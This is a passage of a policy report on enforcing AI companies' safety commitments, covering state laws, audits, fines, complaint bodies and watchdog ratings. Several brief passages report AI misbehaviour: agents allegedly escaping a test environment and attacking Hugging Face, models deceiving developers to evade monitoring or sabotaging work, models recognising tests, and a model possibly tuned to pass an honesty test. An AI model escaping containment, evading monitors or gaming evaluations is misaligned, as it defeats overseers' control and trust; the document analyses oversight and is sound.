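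In Egorov and Harstad's model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a company facing a regulator restrains itself to prevent a law, while activists continue a boycott to make one more likely.

Events in Washington do not settle the matter. In early September 2026, a bipartisan safety bill was gaining support (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled on the morning of 29 September, before the companies signed the accord. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked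 an AI safety bill backed by Senator Mark Warner.

The accord therefore did not cause the talks to stall, though it may have made it easier for politicians not to resume them. It could also help later legislation, because its provisions on internal controls and outside auditors resemble those in state and federal drafts.

Britain may provide the next test of whether voluntary promises displace regulation or lead to it. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which a non-profit foundation drafted. A proposed British law would make evaluations of frontier models mandatory, but Parliament had not passed it by early 2026. If ministers cite the principles as a reason to wait, that would be evidence of displacement.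 If they write similar requirements into the law, that would strengthen the case for voluntary promises as a first step.

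## Monitoring and penalties that would make AI commitments credible

Before 2026, no American law specifically required a frontier AI company to follow its own safety framework. California now does, and New York will from 2027 and Illinois from 2028. But the companies still write these frameworks and can change them, and New York's maximum fine for a first violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales. Outsiders who suspect a breach can report some incidents, but no official body has to give them a ruling.

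### The laws behind the promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

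New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and a new office in the state's financial services department can write further rules. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which adds a yearly audit.

The European Union combines a voluntary code with a binding law. Its AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice published a month earlier describes how to meet them. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show another way that it complies with the Act. The British medicines industry's code is similarly backed by a regulator.

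| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Outside checks | Company describes how it uses them | Company describes how it uses them | Independent audit every year | Code normally calls for outside evaluators of the riskiest models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
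| Who can seek or impose it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, since August 2026 |

The American laws do not cover every capable model. Their computing threshold includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, so a company cannot stay below it by splitting training into stages. But it excludes the computing a model does when people use it, which can also make the model more capable. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

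The state laws may also not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that an executive order by President Trump suggests several ways to challenge them. Senate negotiators have also discussed overriding them. If Congress overrode them without imposing similar duties, the companies' frameworks would largely become voluntary again.

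### Wording precise enough to break

A breach is clear if a company has promised to complete a named test before anyone outside the company uses a model, to withhold the model if it scores above a stated level, and to publish the result by a certain date. A company that promises only to use "appropriate safeguards" can argue that whatever it did was appropriate.

The state laws require companies to address ten subjects in their frameworks, including how they set danger thresholds, protect model weights and manage the risks of using models internally. The companies decide what to do about each one. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". New York's wording is slightly more demanding. In California a company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, while in New York it must describe "in detail"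 how it "handles" each one.

The European code specifies more of the content, but the AI Act behind it also leaves room for judgement. *Beyond Training* cites a critic who argues that the Act delegates critical tasks in defining risk to private actors.

Precise wording can become outdated, as Anthropic found when its models began to pass its quick tests of biological knowledge. A company can reduce this problem by specifying a precise procedure rather than a precise test. It could promise, for example, to let outside experts choose the tests for each model, to wait until they have finished before releasing it, and to publish their conclusion even if the company disagrees.

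The law may also not cover many of the companies' more detailed promises, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate documents for legal compliance. To penalise a breach of one of the more detailed policies, a prosecutor would first have to show that the policy was part of the framework the law requires, or that the company had made a false statement about it.

### Notice before a promise changes

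All three states allow companies to rewrite their frameworks, but a company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The laws don't require advance notice or prevent a company from weakening a safeguard. They therefore permit changes like Anthropic's replacement of its pause commitment, which it published and explained.

Because companies have 30 days to publish a change, one could loosen a requirement, release a model the next day and publish the change a few weeks later. A court might hold that the old version still applied until the change was published, but the statutes are unclear on this.

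A stronger rule would require companies to give notice, perhaps 90 days, before weakening a commitment, and would keep the old wording in force for models already in training. Companies could still tighten their safeguards at once. The notice would give customers, employees and legislators time to object, and a company could no longer drop a rule because a particular model was about to break it. But a company might have to spend three months running a test it knew was useless, so someone outside the company would need the power to grant exceptions.

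New York's new office could provide some of the monitoring needed. It can require companies to report and publish more where this helps safety and transparency, and the law specifically mentions sending frameworks to the office. Companies also need the office's agreement to change when they report on the risks of internal use. In California, a company sets its own schedule, as long as it is reasonable.

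### Auditors and access

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a possible shift from disclosure to verification by outsiders. From January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, the audit works as follows:

1. The company hires an auditor with experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
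2. The auditor receives all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking and copying.
3. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority.
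4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes it with redactions and sends the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

These rules are stricter than those for Nestlé's audit commission, whose budget and chairman's pay were secret. But the company still picks the auditor and can replace it the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient, even though its fee for the current year is safe. The law also entitles the state to see the report only "with redactions", so officials may not be able to tell whether the company has hidden a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

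The audit covers compliance with the law and the company's own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough or whether a model is safe, so a company with weak rules could pass by following them. Chemical companies' certification had the same limitation.

An auditor would be more independent if a public office appointed it and charged the company. New York already divides the cost of administering its law among the large developers. The state could use the same levy to hire auditors for fixed terms of several years, so that no company could dismiss an auditor that reported a breach.

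#### Trials and proposals since 2025

AI companies have already tried several kinds of outside review. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results. Rivals have the expertise to find faults, but participation was voluntary and neither company could penalise the other. Later that year METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Readers learned more from this than they would have from a simple endorsement.

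In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If audit reports stated the level, readers would be less likely to mistake a short review of documents for a full investigation.

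*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that private bodies licensed by the government certify developers that choose to take part. Certification would protect developers from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, which could attract companies that would not otherwise volunteer for an audit. But companies could also choose the most lenient certifier, so the scheme depends on the government's willingness to withdraw certifiers' licences.

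#### Which models an auditor can see

Auditors need to examine more than public products. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face began in a test. The state laws require companies to send officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential. None of the three laws expressly lets the state run its own tests on an unreleased model. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it.

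Technical tools could allow checks between yearly visits. *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models while people use them and finds that commercial technology already supports 15 of them. But those 15 are ready to use only if the company cooperates, so an auditor still needs a legal right to see the logs and confirm that nobody has switched the tools off.

Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which limits what any audit of their behaviour can show.

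### A body to hear complaints

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can observe a company's conduct, a competent body can require the company to justify it, and that body can impose consequences. The paper finds all three in American regulation of medical devices, where the Food and Drug Administration reviews products before sale, holds public committee meetings and can recall a device. It describes the AI companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six it compares.

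The state laws provide part of what is missing. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident, but officials must review only the reports that come from companies and "may" review the rest. Nobody has to tell the person who made a report what came of it. The yearly public reports on incidents will contain anonymised totals, so readers will not learn which companies were involved in which incidents.

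The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under this definition, companies would probably not have had to report most of the 2026 break-ins, which caused no known injuries. Outsiders would also have had nowhere to seek a ruling on whether the developer had kept its safety promises.

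Private lawsuits will not fill the gap. New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits for breaches of their AI laws. California has no express ban, but only its attorney general can seek the fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees in California can sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. This protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it before the bill passed.

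On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit that will enforce state AI laws and investigate harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) lists data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety among the unit's subjects, so it will have to divide its time between frontier models and many other cases. A separate state office handles registration and incident reports. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

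A complaints body for AI could work much like the British medicines tribunal, with a few changes. Anyone could complain, including employees and rival companies, and the body would first decide whether there was enough evidence to proceed. It could then demand contracts, test results and internal messages, because complainants who suspect a breach will rarely have more to go on than a published document. It would publish each ruling with its reasons and put dangerous technical details in a confidential annex. A company that rewrote its framework would remain answerable for what it did under the old version.

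Such a body would need a state regulator behind it, because companies could otherwise ignore rulings they disliked. The body might also receive few complaints at first, as the American alcohol boards did, so it should be able to open cases itself. The New York office could test the idea on a small scale by publishing a reasoned answer to each serious report from the public.

States could also share companies' confidential safety reports with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York's law lets the office pass reports to other government bodies. Officials could then compare what a company has told different states.

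### What a fine would cost

Legislators in New York and California reduced the fines in their AI safety laws before the laws took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the final version cut the maximum fines by 90%. A first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. California had cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million while SB 53 was still a bill. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes in New York "modest" and reported that the governor had pushed the amounts down.

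Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, or about $128,000 a minute. It would earn the maximum fine for a first violation in 7.8 minutes and the maximum for a later violation in about 23 minutes. A $1 million fine every year would be about 0.0015% of sales at that rate, less than a third of the share that British drug companies have paid in charges.

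Under the deterrence condition, these fines have to be compared with the gain from a breach. Suppose a company of Anthropic's size skips a promised week of tests and releases a model a week early, which raises its sales by 1% for that week. The extra revenue is about $12.9 million, so if half goes on costs, the company gains about $6.5 million. A single $1 million fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught.

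The outcome also depends on how a court counts violations. By skipping the tests, the company may have broken its framework, made a false statement about complying with it and published an inadequate report on the model. If the court counted three violations and treated the last two as subsequent ones, the maximum fine in New York would be $7 million. That is slightly more than the gain, but if the company had an even chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $3.5 million and the breach would still be profitable. California could penalise the same conduct, as could Illinois from 2028, which would raise the total.

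New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without registering. The penalty is $1,000 for each day a developer fails to register, which is about what Anthropic earns in half a second.

European fines are far larger. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, annual sales would be $68 billion, so the maximum fine of 3% would be about $2 billion. A fine that size would outweigh the gain in the example even if the chance of paying it were only one in 300. The Commission would still have to prove the breach, and it may hesitate to impose the maximum on an American company during a trade dispute.

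A public lawsuit by a state attorney general could drive away a company's customers and staff, as well as leading to any fine, particularly if the company markets itself on safety. But these losses are harder to predict than a fine, and may matter least to a company whose customers have no good alternative.

### Promises as statements to consumers and investors

A company can break the law by breaking a voluntary promise. If it tells customers that it tests every model for a certain danger, but it does not, the statement may be a deceptive business practice. The Federal Trade Commission has used this approach for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A first case often ends in an order, and the company faces heavy fines if it later violates that order. In 1959, a court held Lorillard in contempt for making tar claims that an earlier order had prohibited.

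Consumer law works better against companies that secretly break a safety promise than against those that openly abandon it. A company that sincerely promised to pause and later announced that it had changed its mind may have told the truth both times. A deception case is much stronger if the company never intended to keep the promise, or if it stopped following the policy but continued to advertise it. Vague statements are also hard to challenge, because courts often treat phrases such as "committed to safety" as ordinary sales talk.

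New York strengthened its general consumer law on the day it completed the RAISE Act. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8811* (2026) records that the governor signed a measure on the attorney general's power to act against unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. Individuals can sue over deceptive practices for their actual losses or $50, whichever is greater, and a court can triple the damages for wilful violations (BillTrack50, 2026). If 100,000 subscribers each recovered $50 from an AI company, it would owe $5 million, five times the RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation. The subscribers would first have to persuade a court that a false safety claim had harmed them, which is difficult if the model worked as they expected.

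The AI laws remove some of these obstacles. All three prohibit materially false or misleading statements about a company's management of catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own framework. The attorney general need not find a customer who relied on the statement. A company can defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time, which gives companies a reason to record how they checked a claim before publishing it.

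Investors could have larger claims, because their losses can run to billions of dollars and there is no cap like those in the state AI laws. US securities law makes a company that sells shares to the public liable for material misstatements in its offering documents, and buyers do not have to prove that it meant to deceive them. The usual legal protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been expected to go public, so precise safety claims in their offering documents could become some of their most enforceable promises.

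Securities law protects people who lose money on shares, and a breach that endangers the public but raises profits may not harm investors until someone discovers it. Companies can also protect themselves by warning that they may change their safety policies at any time, which makes their commitments less useful to everyone else.

### Other ways to make a breach expensive

A regulator that could delay a model's release would not need a large fine. In the example above, the company gains $6.5 million by releasing the model a week early, and that gain would disappear if officials could hold the model back until the company had completed the promised tests. None of the three state laws provides for this. A company must publish its report on a new model before or at the same time as the release, but no one has to approve it. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model already on the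 market. The company then loses future sales, but people have already started using the model.

If the regulator is understaffed, a careful company may wait as long as a careless one for an official decision, so the law would need to set a short deadline.

A public agency that buys AI could also make compliance with a safety framework a condition of its contract and cancel the contract after a serious breach. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's losses, and a whistleblower can receive a share. Drug companies have already paid much more under that law than under the British code. However, a government that badly wants a particular model may ignore a breach, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

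Insurance could make companies pay for poor safety before an accident, as it does for American nuclear plants. Insurers could charge more or refuse coverage to companies that did not let inspectors in. This would work only if AI companies needed the insurance, and none of the three state laws requires them to carry it. Insurers also have little data for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

Liability for harm gives companies another reason to keep their promises. Someone injured by a model could use a breach of the developer's framework as evidence of negligence, although that evidence would not prove that the breach caused the injury. The state AI laws leave other legal duties in place. New York's also makes clear that a developer may argue that someone else was responsible, such as a customer who misused the model.

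### Competition law and joint pledges

AI companies often say they could do more if their rivals did the same, but competition law can make it risky for them to agree to this. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to stop training or to withhold models above a certain level of ability would limit what the companies sell.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to unsafe structures. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A lawyer could raise the same objection if AI companies agreed to a joint pause on the ground that racing each other led to unsafe models.

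The legal risk varies with the pledge. Companies can probably agree on a common format for incident reports or share information about a security flaw, as long as they do not exchange prices or product plans. A shared test is also fairly safe if any developer can use it and each decides for itself what to do with the result. OpenAI's proposed common thresholds, at which developers must show adequate safeguards, are riskier because they could delay products.

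Companies can lower the antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department for its view in advance, as the cigarette makers did in 1964, or by seeking an exemption from Congress. American law also generally protects companies that lobby together, so they can jointly ask for a binding rule that applies to all of them. A government order to pause would be safer still, since the companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing among themselves.

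Waiving competition law altogether could let the largest developers write a threshold that keeps out smaller rivals. An exemption should therefore cover a specific safety measure, expire after a few years and be open to challenge by outsiders. Competition law doesn't excuse a company that breaks a promise it made alone, because rules against cartels don't prevent it from keeping that promise.

### The case against heavier enforcement

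Audits and investigations cost money and take time from people who could be making models safer. The $500 million revenue threshold spares small developers the heaviest duties, and a company with Anthropic's sales can afford a yearly audit. Expertise may be scarcer than money, because few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those people work for the companies or may hope to.

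Sharing secrets with more people is also risky, because an auditor's notes could help a rival copy a model or a criminal defeat its safeguards. The Illinois rules on reading documents at the company's offices are a sensible response, but an auditor who cannot copy a document may struggle to defend a critical finding later. A secure, state-run archive would protect the evidence without leaving the company in sole control of it.

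The most serious objection to penalties is that companies will promise less. The state laws penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so each precise sentence in the framework adds to the company's legal risk. A cautious lawyer would replace "will" with "may" and delete any deadline the company could miss. Anthropic now describes much of its safety roadmap as public goals instead of hard commitments. It gave other reasons for that change, but larger fines would give every company more reason to do the same.

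Penalties could also discourage honesty about small failures. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed four departures from its policy, including a round of tests that it finished three days late. If that policy had been binding under New York's law, four violations could in theory have cost up to $10 million. A court would probably have imposed far less, since the law ties the fine to the severity of the violation. But a company's lawyers might still have advised against publishing the list.

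Governments can reduce both problems by setting a minimum that applies whatever a company's own commitments say, and by treating voluntary disclosure leniently. A company that promptly reports and corrects a minor lapse could receive a published finding without a fine, while one that conceals a breach or profits from it could pay a share of its revenue. Companies would then risk less by making precise promises, because dropping a promise would not free them from the minimum and admitting a small failure would bring only a light penalty.

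## What outside watchdogs need in order to matter

Infant formula campaigners became good at finding breaches because they had members in many countries, a public standard and shared checklists. Companies often kept breaching the standard anyway, because nobody with power acted on the findings. AI watchdogs have a harder job, since the companies control most of the evidence. The watchdogs all rank Anthropic first but disagree on the order of the companies behind it. AI campaigners helped win their clearest concessions in California, where the attorney general could object to a restructuring that OpenAI wanted.

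### How formula campaigners find breaches

A network with members in dozens of countries can visit shops and clinics that a single organisation could not reach. The campaign network IBFAN gave its members standard forms, which made their reports comparable. Others later wrote their own forms. Of the 153 studies that Becker and colleagues reviewed, 78 used or adapted an existing survey tool. IBFAN's was the most common, with 24 studies, followed by the newer NetCode protocol with 13.

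Tello, Silva‐Jaramillo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Compliance*, followed the NetCode protocol in Ecuador's two largest cities:

1. They drew 33 health facilities at random from a list of 426. Three private ones refused to take part, so the team substituted similar ones.
2. They interviewed 330 mothers of children under two at these facilities, and two health workers at each.
3. They visited a small shop near each facility and 11 large stores, where they listed 148 products and checked labels against a standard form.
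4. A media agency monitored nine television channels and 29 radio stations around the clock for three months.

The random draw matters because a company cannot object that campaigners picked the worst hospitals. The research team included people from UNICEF and an IBFAN group, and the health ministry gave the interviewers a letter asking facilities to cooperate. The team found that 91% of the mothers had noticed marketing outside health facilities. The agency counted 2,884 television advertisements, or about 31 a day.

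Ecuador has had a breastfeeding law since 1995, but it covers only milks for children up to 12 months old. Researchers showed that promotion was widespread, but the committee that oversees the law and should have acted on their findings lacked steady funding and coordination and barely functioned.

Funding from outside the industry helped make such findings credible. None of the studies in Becker and colleagues' review disclosed major funding from a formula company, though two reported some industry money and 56 named no funder.

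IBFAN also influences the rules. It lobbies at the World Health Assembly, where only governments can vote, and writes a regular status report on national laws with WHO and UNICEF. According to IBFAN's *Breastfeeding Advocacy Toolkit*, the three organisations have scored those laws since 2020 using criteria they agreed on. The toolkit also includes an investigation by IBFAN and the Swiss group Public Eye, which found added sugar in Nestlé baby foods sold in poorer countries but none in similar products in Switzerland. The two groups published it on the eve of Nestlé's annual meeting, when shareholders were more likely to notice.

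### Who watches the AI companies

AI has no equivalent of the 1981 Code, so each watchdog has to choose its own standard.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies from A+ to F in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. A large donation from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has paid for much of the institute's work. xAI received an F even though its founder, Elon Musk, was an early donor to the institute.

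SaferAI, another non-profit, scores only the written safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 51%, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores.

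The Midas Project compares what companies do with what they promised. Its Watchtower website tracks changes to safety policies and alleged breaches of them. In February 2025 it reported that most of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not met every part of them by the deadline, according to EIN Presswire (2025).

METR needs companies' cooperation to test their models and review their risk reports. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes 12 companies' policies without grading them. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it is examining a tool it helped design. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them.

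Some of this work depends on very few people. Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch (2025), which scored seven companies, but as of July 2026 he had not updated it since September 2025.

### How far the ratings agree

In mid-2025 three watchdogs rated the same five American and British developers within a few weeks of each other. The table shows those ratings, including the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), beside the latest grades. The institute's scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

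| | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 2.64 | 27% | 35% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 2.10 | 17% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 1.76 | 21% | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 1.06 | 5% | 22% |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- (0.88) | 0.62 | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | – | – | – |
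| xAI | F (0.65) | 1.23 | 3% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 0.37 | 1% | – |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | – | – | – |

All three ranked Anthropic first in 2025, but they disagreed about the rest. SaferAI ranked Meta third of the five, while the Future of Life Institute ranked it last. Meta had published a fairly detailed framework, which counts for more when a rating covers only documents.

A rank correlation measures this agreement. It is 1 if two graders put the companies in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. For these five companies, it is 0.8 between the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch, and 0.7 between SaferAI and each of the other two. The graders agree fairly closely, but with only five companies, two random orders would have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

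The graders also share evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence on safety frameworks, along with AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. All the graders rely heavily on what companies publish. The White House scorecard did too, but it put OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic.

Small differences in grade should therefore carry little weight. The choice of method is much less likely to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral. Changes in grades over time are less certain because the institute has added indicators and changed its panel since 2025.

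### What the companies object to

Companies complain that the ratings miss much of their work. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that the reports by the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI did not account for all its safety efforts. The institute partly concedes this, writing that it cannot easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it did not assess how well companies protect model weights because they rarely disclose this. Companies can reduce the problem by answering the institute's survey, but only five of nine did so in 2026. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not respond.

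Some of the institute's choices leave it open to accusations of bias. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against developing superintelligence. These are two of ten indicators in one of six areas, so they would make up only about 3% of the overall score if all areas and indicators were weighted equally.

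One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a campaign group that supported California's AI safety law and later received a subpoena from OpenAI. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. OpenAI still came second, and averaging several experts' grades limits any one person's influence. Publishing the individual grades would let readers check how much each expert affected the result.

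Stelling and colleagues published a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion. Stanford University's transparency index does something similar, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives reasons for each point it awards. A company that thinks a score is wrong can then dispute a specific judgement.

### When a finding led to action

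OpenAI began exploring ways to weaken or end its non-profit parent's control after the board briefly fired Sam Altman in late 2023. Charities, civil rights groups, labour advocates and foundations organised against the plan, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. In the *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust*, non-profits asked California's attorney general to investigate and sue.

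In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control. In October, after an 18-month investigation, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had won concessions to ensure that charitable assets served their purpose and that OpenAI would prioritise safety (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

The campaigners deserve only part of the credit, because Musk had also sued to stop the restructuring. But they petitioned an official who had a duty to protect charitable assets, and OpenAI wanted him to agree not to object. Few AI watchdogs have had the chance to petition someone in that position.

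The agreement also gave campaigners a fixed standard, and a year later the *OpenAI Report Card* graded the company against it. The agreement required OpenAI to add one director who sat on the non-profit's board but not the company's. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The report card concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent, since only two of the 11 directors served on the non-profit's board alone, a count anyone can check.

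### When nothing visible followed

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law, SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the coding model High for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

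Outsiders can't easily settle that dispute, because OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there has been no reported fine or ruling on the complaint.

The Midas Project's next allegation was simpler. In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires and promised in it to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI's next three major releases came without any tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that older framework does not include an assessment of loss of control. Anyone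 could check for the missing tiers by reading the system cards.

Two weeks later, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

The lawsuit centres on the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI for weeks missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped their test environment, although it had assured the public that it constantly monitored such tests. These claims are unproven. The Midas Project may have drawn the state's attention to OpenAI's promises, but an attack with a known victim is a more likely reason for the lawsuit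 than missing risk tiers.

Publicity alone has had ambiguous effects. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a rule in xAI's framework against releasing a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the rule did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. A watchdog that knows only the score cannot tell whether xAI made its models more honest or merely adjusted this one until it passed.

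### Access, money and legal pressure

An evaluator that will need a company's permission to test the company's next model has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it takes no money from the company. In its latest survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to outside evaluators. The answers could help readers judge this risk.

People also move between watchdogs and companies. Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the research centre where METR began, and later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Such moves bring both sides expertise that few people have, but someone who hopes to work for a company may be reluctant to criticise it. Watchdogs could require a waiting period before staff assess a former employer, and could publish any job offers that evaluators receive from companies they are assessing.

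Companies also give money to groups connected with the officials who receive complaints. Sludge's *AI companies are funding the AGs investigating them* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Google gave $250,000 each to the Democratic and Republican associations of state attorneys general. Meta gave each association $200,000, and Amazon gave each $125,000. xAI gave $25,000 to the Democratic association while Bonta, a Democrat, was investigating the company. These donations are a good reason to publish what happens to complaints, though they do not prove that any official treated a company leniently.

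Critics can face legal costs even if nobody sues them. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, as part of its court battle with Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the company demanded the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the subpoenas were meant to find conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that the non-profit Encode had sided with Musk in the case.

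OpenAI had a legitimate interest in learning whether a rival was paying its critics, but it could have found out much less intrusively by requesting only their funding records. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted, at least for a time. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that every insurer he approached afterwards refused him legal coverage, and that at least one cited the dispute. A small watchdog without insurance may have to drop an accurate accusation because it cannot afford to defend it.

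A shared legal defence fund, paid for by foundations with no stake in an AI company, would reduce that danger. *OpenAI #15*, a critical commentary on the subpoenas, suggests a court order barring OpenAI from sending more of them to non-profits without a judge's review.

### What insiders add

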